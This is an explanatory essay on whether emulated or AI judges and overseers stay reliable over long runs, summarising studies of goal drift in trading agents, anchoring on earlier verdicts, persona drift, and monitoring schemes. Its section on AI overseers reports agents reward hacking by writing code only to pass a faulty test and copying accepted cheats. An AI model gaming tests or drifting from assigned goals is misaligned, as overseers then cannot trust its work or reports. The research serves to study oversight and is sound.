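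Some arguments may be dangerous even to review. To limit the exposure, Hanson describes sending copies into a sealed "safe", where they study something private and send out only one bit of information, such as yes or no. An overseer could have a copy read a suspicious argument there and report only whether it was convincing. This would protect the overseer from the argument itself, but if the argument corrupted the copy, the copy would answer "yes" because of that corruption.

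Another possibility is to monitor a mind's internal activity for large changes in its goals without reading the arguments that caused them. This may work better for purpose-built AI than for people, since designers could make an AI easier to interpret. If a few supervisors suspected that their colleagues had been affected too, they could sound an alarm and return everyone to an earlier state.

### Is it right to reset a person?

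Finnveden and colleagues say that frequently resetting human minds, or putting them through some of the tests they describe, would raise severe ethical problems. Those tests might include drugging copies of a person, subjecting them to great stress or leaving them in strange surroundings for years. Finnveden and colleagues don't try to resolve these problems, partly because they also want to know what an unscrupulous institution could do.

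Hanson expects emulated people to see the end of a short-lived copy as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death. Many people already accept losing a few hours of memory when they are sedated for a medical procedure. But in the competitive economy Hanson describes, employers would mostly copy people who were comfortable with ending copies, so the attitude of those copies wouldn't show how most people would feel or whether the practice was right.

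The length of time between resets matters morally as well as practically. A judge who loses a day loses little, but one who loses ten years may have made close friends, changed their mind about important things and become someone who doesn't want to disappear. Competent work calls for long periods between resets, but longer periods mean the person loses more at each reset.

The operators could retire each day's judge instead of ending it. Hanson thinks slow retirement would be very cheap because the cost of running an emulation falls with its speed. A century of daily resets would create about 36,500 retirees. By that reasoning, running them all at a thousandth of normal speed would cost about as much as running 37 working emulations. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that most of the hardware goes into holding the brain's state in memory, which a slow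 mind needs as much as a fast one. This suggests the retirees would cost much more. Storing them without running them would be cheaper, but they might never wake up.

Daily resets would make it difficult to keep an emulated judge's consent up to date. A volunteer might agree to the resets before the scan, and every morning's copy would remember agreeing. If the work was miserable, the judge might object every evening, but the reset would erase the objection and the operators would see a willing volunteer each morning for 100 years. One commenter on Wyeth's proposal fears that people would abuse emulations on private servers where nobody could detect it, and resets would make that abuse easier to hide. At the least, the judge would need a way to send complaints to someone outside the operators' control, and each morning's copy would need to be able to read them before agreeing to another day.

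## Do AI judges modelled on people stay steady over long runs?

Emulated judges don't exist yet, but companies already use language models to review code, moderate posts and mark exams. These models get much of their judgment from people and don't get tired. Their behaviour can still change during a long run, because each answer depends on the text the model has read and written so far.

### How people's judgment gets into a model

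*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually make such a model. They first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, which enables it to imitate many kinds of character. They then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant. They may show it example conversations, reward the kinds of answers that people rate highly, and train it to follow a written set of principles.

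A language model is therefore more like the simulation trained on a diary than like an emulation. It imitates what many people wrote and approved of, without copying any one person's mind. It can also pick up the raters' faults. For example, it would learn to flatter if they preferred flattering answers.

Once training ends, developers normally leave the model's weights alone. These are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text. In outline,

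chance of each possible reply = f(weights, text so far)

A model's weights stay the same during use, so it doesn't tire and a rest would make no difference. But its context, the text so far, grows with every message and action, and any trend in the model's behaviour during a run has to come from there. An operator can clear that context in an instant, whereas a long career also changes a human judge's equivalent of the weights, which nobody can undo.

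### Holding on to a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether AI agents would keep to a goal while managing a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Stocks that served one goal were bad for the other, so the researchers could measure drift from what the agent bought and held. They scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

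In one test, emails and news stories pushed the agent toward a competing goal without ordering it to change. With instructions only to maximise profit, the four models had drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell significantly in every model when the instructions added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions.

In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit first and then switch to reducing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, including those that came after 64 rounds and over 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones. An AI overseer with this weakness might refuse a bad new permission but leave an old one in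 place.

To test whether length itself caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies. The agents seem to have been copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, which looks more like habit than fatigue. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

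Newer models do much better on the first test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put several through 30 rounds of the same kind of pressure in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found practically no drift, although GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did drift. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and showed them its whole history. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer version with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

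Many of the models that failed the longer version had identified the right goal and spent new money correctly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. Each result comes from only ten runs. The newest model in this study is about a year old, so current models may recover more reliably.

### One verdict after another

An AI judge working through a queue has its earlier verdicts in its context. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether code was ready for use or a comment was appropriate for a forum. The models judged each item either alone or after 5 to 50 others, where either 90% of the earlier answers were "yes" or 90% were "no".

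On average, the earlier answers shifted the next one toward agreement with them by about five percentage points. The shift was about twice as large on items that the model answered inconsistently when given them alone. A run of "no" answers had about one and a half times the effect of a run of "yes" answers.

For an AI reviewing an agent's requests, nearly all the earlier verdicts would be approvals. If the overseer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion shifted five points toward approval, it would catch 79 of 100 harmful actions instead of 84. A rise of about 0.2 in the criterion would produce that shift.

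This shift doesn't seem to grow. Five earlier answers had the same effect as 50, and Temkit cites other work in which drift during long conversations settled at a stable level. This fits the model of drift with a pull better than the one with only random steps. However, 50 answers is less than a morning's work for a busy reviewer. The true effect may also be smaller than measured. Temkit discarded about 7% of the answers as unreadable, and under the least favourable assumption about what they would have been, the effect almost vanishes.

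People who judged coloured dots without feedback shifted the other way, saying "yes" more readily after many "no" answers. Temkit also cites evidence that models generally lean toward "no", while people tend toward "yes". Learning from human text evidently doesn't give a model the same biases as a human judge.

Long inputs can also reduce accuracy. Temkit summarises studies which found that models use the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle, and that they perform worse as conversations get longer. One study reported accuracy losses of up to 73% when models judged items after many others instead of separately.

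If the hospital gave an AI overseer a whole day's log at once, the overseer might therefore be more likely to miss a deletion at noon than one just before midnight. A tired person might miss it too, but rest could help with fatigue. The model would have the same weak spot the next morning unless someone split the log into shorter pieces. According to one recent analysis, the weakness comes from the design of these networks and exists before any training, which would mean the models did not learn it from people.

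### Conversations that change the character

Some conversations move a model away from its usual assistant character. To measure this, Lu and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 roles, from editors to ghosts, and recorded each model's internal activity. Subtracting the average for these roles from the activity during ordinary assistant replies gave them a direction, the "assistant axis", along which they could measure how assistant-like any reply was.

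This character seems to have human origins. When the researchers took two models that had not yet been trained as assistants and pushed them along the axis, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and mentioned a religious purpose less often.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved far from it when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Replies further from the assistant end of the axis were more likely to lead to harmful answers, though the correlation was only moderate.

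The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. The drift therefore did not look like a gradual wearing down, and a model that had drifted might come back when the conversation returned to coding.

That is fairly reassuring for monitoring, which mostly involves practical, well-defined questions. It is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to deliberate for centuries about what matters, because many of those conversations would be about minds, suffering and the model's own nature.

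Lu and colleagues also found a way to keep a model in its usual character. Whenever the model's internal activity fell below a typical level on the axis, their software pushed it back up. In two of the models, this reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without hurting performance on ordinary tests. Nobody can do this to a human overseer, but the method would also preserve any mistakes that are part of the model's usual character.

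### Models left to talk to each other

Two copies of a model may drift further when no person is there to change the subject. In 2025, Anthropic reported a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4. According to Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, free conversations between two copies typically turned almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy, then to mutual gratitude, and ended in something like religious rapture.

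*Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's finding that, even in tests that gave models specific tasks or roles, the models reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

A common explanation is that a slight tendency grows each time one copy of a model responds to the other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* develops this idea by comparison with AI images that people copy again and again. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 turns (1.1³⁰) and 117 times after 50. Groups of like-minded people also push one another toward extremes, but two copies of a model are more alike than any two people.

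Where these conversations end up depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises an experiment with 200 conversations per model, each lasting 30 turns. The most common topic for Claude Opus 4 was consciousness, at about 35% of conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was "performativity", at about 46%, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, at about 50%. An organisation that let a panel of copies deliberate for a long time would need to find out where that model tends to end up.

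### Would AI overseers correct one another?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a large group of AI overseers would notice when one member went wrong. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

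Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating continued even after an AI reviewer was added to read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating spread because an "accepted" label works as permission and because even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that passes the test.

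Warnings worked better if they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. This fell to 12 when an honest teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to two after a second warning. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The first warning, when early, cut cheating by about four-fifths, much like the effect of a single dissenter in Asch's experiments on people.

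Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted one cheater, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The share reached only 12% when honest agents in the network posted warnings.

These agents only solved programming problems and did not oversee any work. But AI overseers who could see one another's verdicts might learn in the same way to accept a certain kind of violation, as the shuttle engineers came to accept damaged O-rings. Recording each verdict before showing it to the others would keep them from learning it this way.

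Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a developer should test the exact model it plans to use.

### Steady but wrong

A judge that stays steady over a long run may still judge poorly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%.

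Even 60% may be partly luck. Coin tosses would score 60% or higher about 4% of the time, and if ten models guessed independently, at least one would score that high about a third of the time. Baig and colleagues report that almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

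The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, which answered without discussing the proposals first. The researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, and Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that were strongly held afterward. Before the discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%.

Fable 5's errors may also have followed a pattern. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers it. Asking the model again would not remove that kind of error. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) similarly found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that polling the same AI judge repeatedly adds little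 when its errors are correlated.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluation fails, warns that adding layers of AI judges to evaluate other AI judges can make their verdicts consistent with one another while moving them away from human judgment. For example, a shared preference for fluent writing over accurate writing could grow at each layer. Operators would then learn very little from agreement between the judges.

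A steady error is at least easier to measure and correct than one that changes. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could spot unsound research proposals, using experts' judgments as the standard. The table shows how one model, Llama 3.3 70B, did with an ordinary prompt and a more aggressive one.

| Prompt | Unsound proposals caught | Sound proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 100% |
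| Aggressive | 55.6% | 74.4% |

With the aggressive prompt, the model's d′ was about 0.8. A judge with that sensitivity who caught only 5.4% of unsound proposals would wrongly reject about 0.8% of sound ones, and the model rejected none under the ordinary prompt. The new prompt may therefore have changed only the model's criterion. That change was worth making, but no choice of criterion would fix the model's poor ability to tell good proposals from bad ones.

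### What does a fresh start restore?

Temkit recommends judging every item in a new context, which completely prevents earlier verdicts from influencing later ones. This costs more because the operator has to resend the instructions each time. Where that is too expensive, Temkit suggests mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no".

Longer tasks need some memory, so the operator has to decide what to pass on. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When the same agent continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. The notes carried over about a fifth of the difference, and the samples were small enough that even this could be chance.

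The models in Menon and colleagues' study were given a full history instead, and many inherited its drift. The two results suggest that a short handover is safer than a complete transcript. It is also easier for a person to check. But a judge that keeps only short notes, like a reset emulation, may miss a pattern that builds up over months.

Once Menon and colleagues clarified that the agent had to use the entire budget, including the money in stocks it already held, GPT-5-mini consistently followed the goal after a takeover, but most other models improved little or not at all. In another test, the researchers replaced the original goal with its opposite but kept the history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched. People with long-standing habits can also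 ignore a new rule, but an operator who doubts that a model has adopted its new instructions can delete the old history.

A fresh context can't correct anything in the weights, such as a blind spot the model learned from its raters. The weights will also change over the centuries if developers keep replacing their models. Yang and colleagues show that scores can change when the judge does, even if the answers are identical. They tested successive sizes of one family of models and successive releases of another, and only the step from the smallest model to the second smallest brought a robust improvement.

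If developers trained each new judge partly on its predecessor's verdicts, small changes could pass from model to model, as they do between generations of human judges. But a retired model stays the same, so its operators could run it on new cases 1,000 years later and measure how far its successors' verdicts had moved from its own.
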